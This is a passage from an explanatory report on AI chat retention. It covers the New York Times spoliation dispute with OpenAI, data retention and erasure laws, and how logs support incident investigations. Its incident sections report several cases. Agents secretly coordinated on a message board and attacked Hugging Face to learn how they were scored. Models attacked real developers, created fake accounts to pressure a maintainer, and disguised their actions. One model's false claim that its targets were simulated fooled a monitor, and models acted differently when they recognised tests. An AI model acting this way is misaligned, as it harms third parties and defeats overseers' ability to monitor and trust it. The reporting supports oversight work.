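On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Wang postponed deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

The publishers filed a much longer brief on 9 July. They say an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, admitted in April that the company could search its logs and already had collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had told the court for two years that such searches were impractical. The public version blacks out much of his testimony, so outsiders can't judge how complete the admission was.

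The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They say it deleted billions of consumer chats and almost all its logs from developers, and compressed tens of billions of other chats on at least 24 occasions. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting while Wang's order was in force, that this removed more than a million conversations chosen for the 20 million sample, and that OpenAI replaced them with others.

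They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their articles, and to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise. They also want her to tell the jury about these findings and to make OpenAI pay their costs.

OpenAI's spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false", O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. In its formal response on 14 August, the company argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI has also accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how much its staff used OpenAI's models.

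Rule 37(e) applies only to lost data, so it fits the chats that OpenAI permanently erased better than the compressed ones, which are expensive to search but still exist. The publishers may be able to show that the erasure harmed them, because the two older collections contain no examples of ChatGPT looking up current articles online. Intent is harder to prove. For deletions before May 2025, OpenAI can say that it was following its published policy and its users' wishes, although the Times had asked it in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's output. That explanation is much weaker for deletions after Wang's order.

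The publishers may not need to prove intent to deprive for deletions made after the order, because another part of Rule 37 lets judges punish a party for disobeying a discovery order, even if the party was only careless. The timing of each deletion would matter, because the order stopped covering new data on 26 September, more than two months before OpenAI produced the sample.

The motion appears to be undecided. In late November 2026, a timeline in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* listed no ruling on it, though OpenAI might have left out a ruling against it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had also not yet decided whether OpenAI made fair use of the articles.

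### Where the line falls

Taken together, the cases suggest that what matters most is when a party could foresee the dispute and what it did next.

| What happens to the record | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Nobody stores it | Not spoliation, but a judge might order the party to start storing it |
| A routine schedule erases it before anyone foresees a dispute | Lawful, unless a statute requires the party to keep it |
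| The same schedule continues after a dispute is foreseeable | Spoliation, if the party could reasonably have stopped it |
| Someone erases it because of the dispute | Strong evidence of intent, and possibly a crime |

The first row is less certain than it looks. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site that kept no visitor logs. The judge held that visitor data counted as stored information even when it was only in the server's working memory, and ordered the site to start saving it. She didn't punish the site for not saving it earlier. Prompts under zero data retention also pass through working memory, so a court could try to extend this reasoning to them. But *Bunnell* is one trial judge's ruling, and Wang's order covered only data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

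A party also can't safely start using disappearing records once it expects a lawsuit or investigation. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), the head of a company that sold nutritional supplements learned that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating him. The next day he moved his business conversations to Signal and turned on automatic deletion. The judge allowed an inference that the lost messages were unfavourable. Someone who hires a lawyer and then discusses the accident only in temporary chats takes a similar risk. They could argue that nobody has to write down their thoughts for an opponent to read, but that is a better argument for keeping quiet than for typing the thoughts into a system that stores them for 30 days and then erases them.

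A deletion policy doesn't protect a company that adopts it with a particular lawsuit in mind. Rambus, which designed memory chips, planned to sue manufacturers over its patents and held "shred days" under a new retention policy. In *Micron v. Rambus* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the shredding was spoliation (destruction of evidence), because Rambus could foresee the lawsuits by the second shred day.

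This is a problem for large AI companies because they are nearly always in some lawsuit. A provider can still shorten its retention period to protect users from police and hackers in general. But if OpenAI had moved all its consumers to zero data retention while the Times was demanding their chats, the publishers would have argued that it was destroying evidence, or at least preventing its creation, whatever the benefit to privacy. A provider that wants its assistant to forget is safer adopting that design early, and it should be able to exempt records from deletion when an existing dispute requires them.

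### When the assistant decides what to delete

Some assistants don't delete memories on a fixed schedule. A decay formula like the one in *SuperLocalMemory* is still fairly predictable, because anyone who knows the settings and how often the system has used a memory can work out when it will disappear. A language model that edits its own memory is less predictable. It may delete a record of the user's panic attacks but keep a restaurant preference, and neither the user nor the provider may be able to explain why.

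Before a dispute, the method of deletion probably makes little legal difference. A user has no more duty to preserve an assistant's memories than to keep old shopping lists, and a provider can choose an erratic deletion method as freely as a regular one. But a provider that chose an erratic method would have more trouble if someone later accused it of deleting selectively, because it couldn't point to a schedule that treated every record alike. A log of the time of each deletion and the rule that triggered it would help, even without the deleted text.

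Once a dispute is foreseeable, it is hard to defend letting the assistant decide what to delete. Donato faulted Google for relying on hundreds of employees to decide which messages mattered, and those employees knew about the lawsuit. An assistant may not know about a dispute, or may consider a memory unimportant for reasons unrelated to evidence. The user or company therefore needs a way to stop the deletion. If the product has no such setting, it would be reasonable to export the relevant memories and chats immediately, and again whenever they change.

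Rewriting a memory can also lose evidence. When ChatGPT updates its memories, "has panic attacks" might become "had panic attacks in the spring". The new version may be more accurate, but the driver's lawyers could want to see the earlier one. A hold that only prevents deletion wouldn't preserve it, so the system would also have to keep old versions.

Intent is the most difficult issue. Suppose an agent that manages the user's email reads a message from the user's lawyer, concludes that a chat would damage the case and deletes it. Rule 37(e) allows its severe sanctions only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. If the user had told the agent to remove anything that might hurt them in court, a judge could easily find that intent. If the user had only asked it to keep their files tidy, the agent's reasoning would be weak evidence of what the user wanted. But a user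 who noticed the deletion and let the agent continue would be in a position much closer to Google's.

A company might face a stricter standard. Courts often hold employers responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs, and an opponent could argue that an AI agent with the same duties should count as an employee. The company would answer that the agent is a tool that malfunctioned. Even if it won that argument, it would have to show that it took reasonable steps to control a tool it had allowed to delete records.

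A legal hold also reduces the user's privacy. To preserve only the memories about the accident, the assistant has to identify them correctly, and it may be unclear whether a sleep problem is related. A cautious lawyer would preserve everything, so the assistant would forget nothing until the lawsuit ended.

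## Which laws require records to be kept or erased?

The duty to preserve evidence begins with a dispute, but some statutes require companies to keep or erase records even when nobody is suing. The main European and American statutes give users of ordinary consumer assistants several ways to have their data erased, and none requires the provider to store every conversation. Record-keeping requirements apply mostly to regulated professions and to systems used for important decisions about people.

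### Erasure in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its storage limitation principle lets a company keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. The law doesn't set a number of days, so a provider has to justify each retention period it chooses, such as 30 days for a deleted chat or two years for a flagged one.

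Persistent memory fits this principle poorly because its purpose, helping with future conversations, has no obvious end. A provider could argue that the user's panic attacks remain relevant for as long as the account is open. It would have more trouble defending a two-year-old note about a cough if the assistant had never used the note.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, which they can use when, for example, a company no longer needs their data or they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company must erase the data "without undue delay" and has a month, or three months for complex requests, to tell the person what it has done.

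The two exceptions that matter most for assistants let a company keep data that it needs for "compliance with a legal obligation" or for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". The legal obligation has to come from EU or national law, so an American order like the one OpenAI received in 2025 doesn't meet the first exception, although a company might still rely on the second. Both exceptions cover only the data that is necessary, so a company can't refuse to erase a whole account because one chat is relevant to a lawsuit.

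### Inferences and summaries

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to" an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both personal data, because the definition includes opinions and assessments about someone. An assistant's note that its user "may be afraid to drive" is the same kind of assessment, even if the user never wrote it. In 2022, the court also held that the GDPR's stricter protection for sensitive data, including health data, covers data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact.

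The legal definition of personal data has limits. In *YS* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not personal data, although the facts it contained about the applicant were. A provider might similarly argue that an assistant's general reasoning about insomnia isn't about the user. But a memory exists to describe the user, so this argument would rarely help.

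California's privacy law covers inferences less completely. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can demand to see them. But the right to deletion covers only information that the business collected "from the consumer". That clearly includes the user's own sentence about panic attacks, but a provider could argue that it must show the user the note about driving and doesn't have to delete it.

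The California law applies to businesses above certain thresholds, which the large AI companies exceed. Businesses have 45 days to respond to a request and can take another 45. They can still keep information they need to maintain security, complete a transaction or meet a legal duty. A 2024 amendment confirmed that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. European data protection authorities said the same year that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Neither the amendment nor the European statement gives providers a reliable way to remove one person's data from a model's weights.

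### Children's data

The American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers online services aimed at children under 13, and other services that know a user is that young. These services can keep a child's information only as long as is "reasonably necessary" for the purpose they collected it for, and parents can have it deleted. Since April 2026, companies have also had to follow an amended rule that forbids keeping the information indefinitely and requires a written retention policy.

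In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the government's allegations that it had broken this law with its voice assistant, Alexa. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. It also alleged that when parents asked for deletion, Amazon failed to remove written transcripts from all its databases. An assistant that deletes a child's chat but keeps a memory drawn from it would invite the same complaint.

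### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 12*. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works.

The logs that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires are closer to records of actions than to transcripts of conversations. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a provider might record which tool an agent called and when, without the user's words. Such a log may not be enough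 if the danger lay in what the assistant said.

Two further articles set how long the logs must be kept. *Article 19*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, applies to providers, and *Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, applies to deployers, meaning organisations that use the system in their work. Providers and deployers must keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, "of at least six months", unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The Act's definition of a deployer, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who consults an assistant at home has no duty to keep logs.

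Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so the duty depends partly on how the system is designed. If the only logs are on a business customer's own servers, only the customer has to keep them. If the only logs are on a private user's phone, perhaps nobody has to keep them, although the system must still be able to create them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, and did not change the wording of the three articles on logs. Systems already on the market before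 the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The delay was partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one by then, on quality management.

### Is a general assistant high-risk?

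Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing, with an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision's outcome. The exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and an assistant that judges its user's creditworthiness from stored memories would probably be doing that.

The same assistant can help someone sleep and rank job applicants, but only the second use is on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's advertising promoted them.

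If the final guidelines keep the draft's approach, the provider of a general assistant might have to keep logs for all users, including people who only ask about sleep. That would be bad for privacy, and it would give providers a reason to clearly rule out high-risk uses or sell a separate product for them. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

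### Financial and medical records

Financial rules require firms to keep records of their conversations as well as their activities. American brokers must keep communications "relating to its business as such" for at least three years, and some trading records for six. Registered investment advisers must generally keep their records for five. In the EU, MiFID II requires investment firms to keep records of their services and transactions, including phone calls and electronic messages about client orders, even if no trade follows. Firms must keep these calls and messages for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks.

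These record-keeping duties apply to the regulated firm, whatever software it uses. A broker can use a model under zero data retention if the broker stores the required messages itself. A provider doesn't become a broker because its general assistant explains what a bond is, but a company that sold personalised investment advice through an assistant might have to register as an adviser and keep the required records.

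California also requires psychologists and family therapists to keep patients' records for at least seven years after treatment ends, and longer for children. If a therapist assigns a journaling tool and puts the entries in the patient's file, the user's description of the panic attacks could become part of that record. So the tools most likely to qualify for therapist privilege may also be unable to erase what users write.

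### Reports of child abuse and AI incidents

American law requires online providers that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Under a 2024 amendment, they must preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. They must also preserve reasonably accessible files that give context, which could include part of a conversation.

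The law expressly doesn't require providers to search for this material, so a provider that can't read its users' chats may never have anything to report or preserve. This is one of the strongest objections to designs that keep providers from seeing content.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report safety incidents. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within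 24 hours.

Under the bill, a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document, for example to protect a trade secret, must "retain the unredacted information for five years". The bill does not require developers to store users' conversations.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same five-year rule for redacted information. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The state's financial regulator will enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

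California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. A developer with few records could fail to notice an incident, and then neither deadline would start.

### Companion chatbots

Some states regulate chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, and memory helps determine which products these laws cover. California's 2025 law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, including by being "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". New York's definition of an AI companion includes "retaining information on prior interactions" to personalise later ones. A general assistant with persistent memory is more likely to meet these definitions than one without it, although New York's also requires other features, such as asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

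Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but neither requires operators to keep the conversations. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the report can't include personal information. An operator could meet this duty with a running count of referrals.

### The duties compared

| Law | Who is bound | What they must erase, keep or report | How long | Is an ordinary consumer assistant covered? |
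|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies serving people in the EU | Erase personal data that they no longer need or that a person validly asks them to erase | One month to respond to a request, or three if complex | Yes |
| California privacy law | Larger businesses serving Californians | Erase information collected from the consumer, on request | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | Yes, but perhaps not its inferences |
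| US children's privacy law | Services aimed at under-13s or aware of a user that young | Erase the child's data when a parent asks or the purpose ends | No fixed period | Only if it is aimed at children or knows of a child user |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Keep event logs | At least six months, under duties that start in 2027 or 2028 | Usually not, but the draft guidelines could change this |
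| EU and US financial rules | Investment firms, brokers and advisers | Keep certain conversations and records of transactions | Generally three to seven years | No, unless a regulated firm uses it for its business |
| US law on child abuse material | Online providers | Report material they find and keep the report's contents | One year | Yes, if the provider finds such material |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Report critical incidents; keep unredacted safety documents | 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York to report; five years for documents | The developer may be, but has no duty to keep chats |
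| California and New York companion laws | Operators of companion chatbots | Follow a suicide protocol; in California, report the number of crisis referrals | Yearly report from July 2027 in California | Possibly, especially if it has memory |

### A memory behind a trade

Suppose the user with panic attacks lives in Ireland, and an investment firm manages their savings through its own assistant. The assistant remembers that the user "has had panic attacks since the accident and may have to stop working". It concludes that the user can't afford large losses, sells some of their shares and buys a bond fund. Two months later, the user withdraws consent to the firm's use of their health data and demands that it erase the memory.

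The user has a good claim to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR. But MiFID II requires the firm to ask how much the client can afford to lose, check that the investments it chooses suit the client, and keep a record of that assessment. The firm therefore has to separate the memory from its record of why the trade was suitable.

| Record | What the firm should probably do |
|---|---|
| The memory, its embedding and any summaries that repeat it | Erase them, so that the assistant can't use them again |
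| The order and the part of the action log that shows how the assistant placed it | Keep them for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
| The suitability assessment | Keep it, but without the panic attacks if the user's finances are enough to explain the decision |
| Messages in which the user discussed or approved the trade | Keep them for the same period |
| An unrelated chat about sleep | Erase it |

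The third row is the hardest case. If the assistant wrote "low tolerance for losses because of expected drop in income", the firm can explain the trade without mentioning the user's health. But if it relied on the panic attacks themselves, removing them would make the record inaccurate, and the firm would have a good reason to keep them. The firm should restrict access to the record, erase it when the retention period ends, and has to tell the user what it has kept and why. It can avoid this problem more easily if the assistant records only the financial facts from the start.

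The result would be different if the user had asked a general assistant to log in to a broker's website and place the trade. The broker would have to keep the order, but the assistant's provider isn't an investment firm, so MiFID II doesn't require it to keep the memory. The provider might be justified in keeping some data if a dispute over the trade were likely, but the possibility that any customer might sue one day is a much weaker justification.

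The AI Act probably wouldn't apply to either trade, since Annex III doesn't list investment management. But if a bank's assistant used the memory to assess the user for a loan after December 2027, Article 26 would require the bank to keep the assistant's logs with the other records it keeps under financial services law.

The wording of the two European laws is circular. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where there is a legal duty to keep the data. The most sensible reading is that the bank must keep the logs it needs for the required period, and the GDPR limits how much personal detail they contain and how long the bank may keep them afterward. The Court of Justice could read the two laws differently.

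A user who thinks the assistant's trade was a mistake may not want everything erased. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, they can ask the firm to keep data they need for a legal claim but stop using it for other purposes. The assistant would no longer use its record of the panic attacks, and the user would still have evidence of why it sold the shares.

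## What does forgetting cost safety audits and incident investigations?

When an agent with memory does something harmful, the cause may lie in a conversation from weeks before. Suppose that on 1 March the user with panic attacks tells an agent to find a therapist that day, whatever it costs. The agent saves a note that price doesn't matter for medical appointments. On 10 April the user asks for a routine eye test, and the agent reads the note and pays for an expensive private clinic. On 20 April the agent deletes the note while tidying its memory. The user notices the charge in June.

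By then the memory page doesn't explain the agent's choice. If the provider repeats the request with the June memory, the agent will probably choose an ordinary optician, and the provider may wrongly conclude that the user asked for the expensive clinic. An investigator would need several kinds of record to find the real cause.

| Record | What it would show about the eye test |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The user never asked for an expensive clinic |
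| The memory as it stood on 10 April | The note about price |
| Action log | Which clinics the agent compared, what it paid, and when it removed the note |
| Model version and settings | Which model to use in a repeat test |
| Links between sessions and accounts | The note came from the conversation on 1 March, and other users' agents may have written similar ones |

If every record expired after 30 days, the conversation of 1 March would be gone by the end of that month. Even if someone complained on the day of the booking, investigators could no longer find out where the note came from. The records have to last from when the agent writes the memory until the investigation ends.

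The Decoder reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, and also to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including its instructions, written reasoning and actions.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

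In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, many of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave each other messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events for METR during six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face's server logs might have shown the break-in, but not this motive.

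Links between the agents mattered as much as any single transcript. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote them and found that some agents were assigning work to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that originated with one coordinator.

They nearly missed how important that coordinator was. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. They thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave them a much larger set covering nearly every agent that had used the board, and they learned that the name usually referred to the coordinator.

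The agents were active on the board from 8 to 13 July, so a strict 30-day limit would have erased the last of these transcripts by 12 August, three days before the third visit. A company that knows about an incident can suspend deletion, and OpenAI had disclosed this one by 21 July. But suspending deletion that day would have saved only records from 21 June onwards. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and a 30-day limit would have erased the earliest signs of the problem before anyone knew to look for them.

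With zero retention, investigators would have had no transcripts. The message board might have survived, because the agents had left their messages as files in another system, but investigators would have had to guess at the reasoning behind the messages.

Keeping everything didn't give the investigators a perfect record either. They estimate they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had disguised, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. They couldn't question or re-run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

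### Replaying an incident

Investigators can also use records to test a model's explanation of what it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to do this after its own tests of hacking ability went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the problem within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to the company's model Claude Mythos 5.

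In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The model's written reasoning included the excuse that the people it targeted were part of the simulation.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this excuse by recreating the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 again reasoned that its targets weren't real, and again on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Someone with only the original transcript might have attributed the incident to an honest mistake.

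To design the replay, the researchers needed the original instructions, the setup of the exercise, the transcript and the same version of the model. A 30-day rule would have left enough time for AISI's first report, published on 4 August, but the July transcripts would have been deleted well before the October study. Zero retention would have left the data transfers as the main evidence. AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A 30-day rule would have limited that search to the most recent month, and zero retention would have made it impossible.

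Anthropic changed its mind about some of its own incidents after a similar exercise. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation.

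The company then restarted the models from particular points in the old transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. In its later assessment, Anthropic reports that clearer signs of a real target made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third, unreleased model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but it usually carried on when the company re-ran it.

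A fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't notice it until August, when it found the transcripts while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and found no other cases as serious as these four. If the company had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the January ones would have disappeared in February, and probably nobody would have learned of the incident.

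### When outsiders see only a summary

Audits that look for risks before anything goes wrong have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults and that monitoring would probably limit the damage if they did. Some of that monitoring examines the models' past activity, so it needs stored records.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of that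 version were likely to be too optimistic.

But the reviewers had only the internal version of the report, not the transcripts behind it. They could judge whether the argument followed from the examples but couldn't check whether Anthropic had described the examples correctly or chosen typical ones. A deletion rule would put every reviewer in that position permanently, because only the report would survive.

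Giving reviewers access to more evidence doesn't necessarily give the public more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR was free to say so. Withheld evidence can also come out later, for instance if a court or regulator demands it.

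### Deaths and missed warnings

Lawsuits over harm to users rely on ordinary consumer chats. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork about seven months before he died, and his parents found the conversations on his phone afterward. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that persistent memory was among the features that made him dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the full history shows ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times.

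If ChatGPT had erased every chat after 30 days, Adam's parents would have found only the last month of conversations, and OpenAI would have lost many of the answers it cites in its defence. Saved memories might have survived, but they would have contained the system's notes about Adam rather than ChatGPT's replies to him.

Records are harder to get when the victim isn't the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and himself in Connecticut in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. In its complaint, the estate draws on videos he had posted of his conversations and says that OpenAI declined to provide the full history.

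The Canadian province of British Columbia has received the same refusal. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and stepbrother at home, and then an educational assistant and five children at her former school. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI banned her account but didn't tell the police, and she opened a second one.

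The province sued in September. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended alerting the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI said after the shooting that the shooter's activity hadn't met its threshold for a referral. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the conversations have never become public and that no court has tested the allegations. The Stored Communications Act may give OpenAI a legal basis for refusing to share the chats. But without them, nobody outside the company can judge whether the warning was as clear as the province says.

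The effect of forgetting here would have depended on how OpenAI had designed it. If the company had been unable to read the chats, it would have had nothing to flag. If software had scanned each message and then discarded it, OpenAI could still have banned the account, but it could have shown the police only an alert, not the words that triggered it. A threat that emerged gradually over several conversations might not have triggered an alert. A provider also has to keep something from a banned account to recognise the user if they come back, though a phone number or payment card might be enough.

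*'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets* (Newman, 2026) reports that the shooting and a weapons raid by French police intensified the argument about what providers should do when users reveal such plans. Therapists in many states must act on a serious threat, and it seems odd to ask nothing of a company whose own staff were alarmed.

But unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a provider has to pick a few dangerous people out of a huge number of users. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a scan finds all of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,100 people, of whom 99% would be harmless. Human reviewers could rule out many, such as novelists, but police would still visit some innocent people. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI said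 in August 2025 that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

Some providers have indeed alerted the police, but successful warnings are hard to count, because an attack that never happens rarely makes the news.

### How long before anyone looks?

Investigators often need a record long after the assistant created it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June 2026. The government didn't hear about the breach until September, so officials couldn't start asking for records until then, although OpenAI may have known sooner. The table compares this delay in notifying the government with other delays.

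| Case | Date of an early record | When someone needed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 8 July 2026 | 15 August 2026, when METR's investigators got the larger set | 38 days |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026, when the government learned of the breach | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026, when the company found it | About 7 months |
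| Adam Raine | September 2024 | April 2025, when his parents opened his phone | About 7 months |
| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | February 2026, when the attack took place | About 8 months |

All five gaps are longer than 30 days and shorter than a year. The sample is small, and it is biased because an incident whose records were lost might never have been discovered. But it suggests that a 30-day limit would often be too short.

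Anthropic can keep a conversation for up to two years if it was flagged, and Google can keep one for up to three years if it was reviewed. Any of the five gaps would fit within either limit. OpenAI does not commit to a fixed period.

Anthropic can keep safety scores for five years after deleting the conversations they describe. An auditor could use those old scores to count how often a system flagged conversations, but not to check whether the flags were correct. A user whose conversation scored high would also have no way to show that it was, for example, about a novel.

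### The case for keeping less

Almost none of these records are ever needed. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. Consumer chats may well contain a higher share of serious harm, but the courts and investigators who have used them have looked at only a tiny fraction of them. A provider that keeps every conversation for two years in case a few prove important exposes all its users to warrants, leaks and curious staff.

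Stored logs also attract attackers, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents targeted the platform partly to look for records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the scoring worked. Provider logs full of users' private medical and financial details would tempt human criminals far more.

The best argument for forgetting is that audits can mostly use test data. The agents in the Hugging Face, Mythos 5 and Claude incidents misbehaved during tests run by OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic. A provider could erase its customers' conversations after a day and still keep every test transcript for years without harming anyone's privacy. These investigations therefore don't show that providers need to store consumer chats.

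Test data is limited, though, because models may behave differently when they seem to recognise a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident with newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The company is therefore cautious about applying the result to real use. It also admits that its tests before release hadn't led it to expect misconduct this serious. Some misuse appears only in real traffic, and the Raines could not have learned from any test what ChatGPT had said to their son.

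A provider might keep only flagged conversations to get most of the benefit, but the filter can miss the cases that matter most. Anthropic checked whether a new set of monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught the three incidents it had first disclosed. They missed the one involving Mythos 5, the most worrying of the three, because the monitor also accepted the model's insistence that nothing was real. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it. But if the company had relied on the new monitors to decide what to keep, it would have deleted the transcript it most needed.

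## Can investigators have the records without exposing users?

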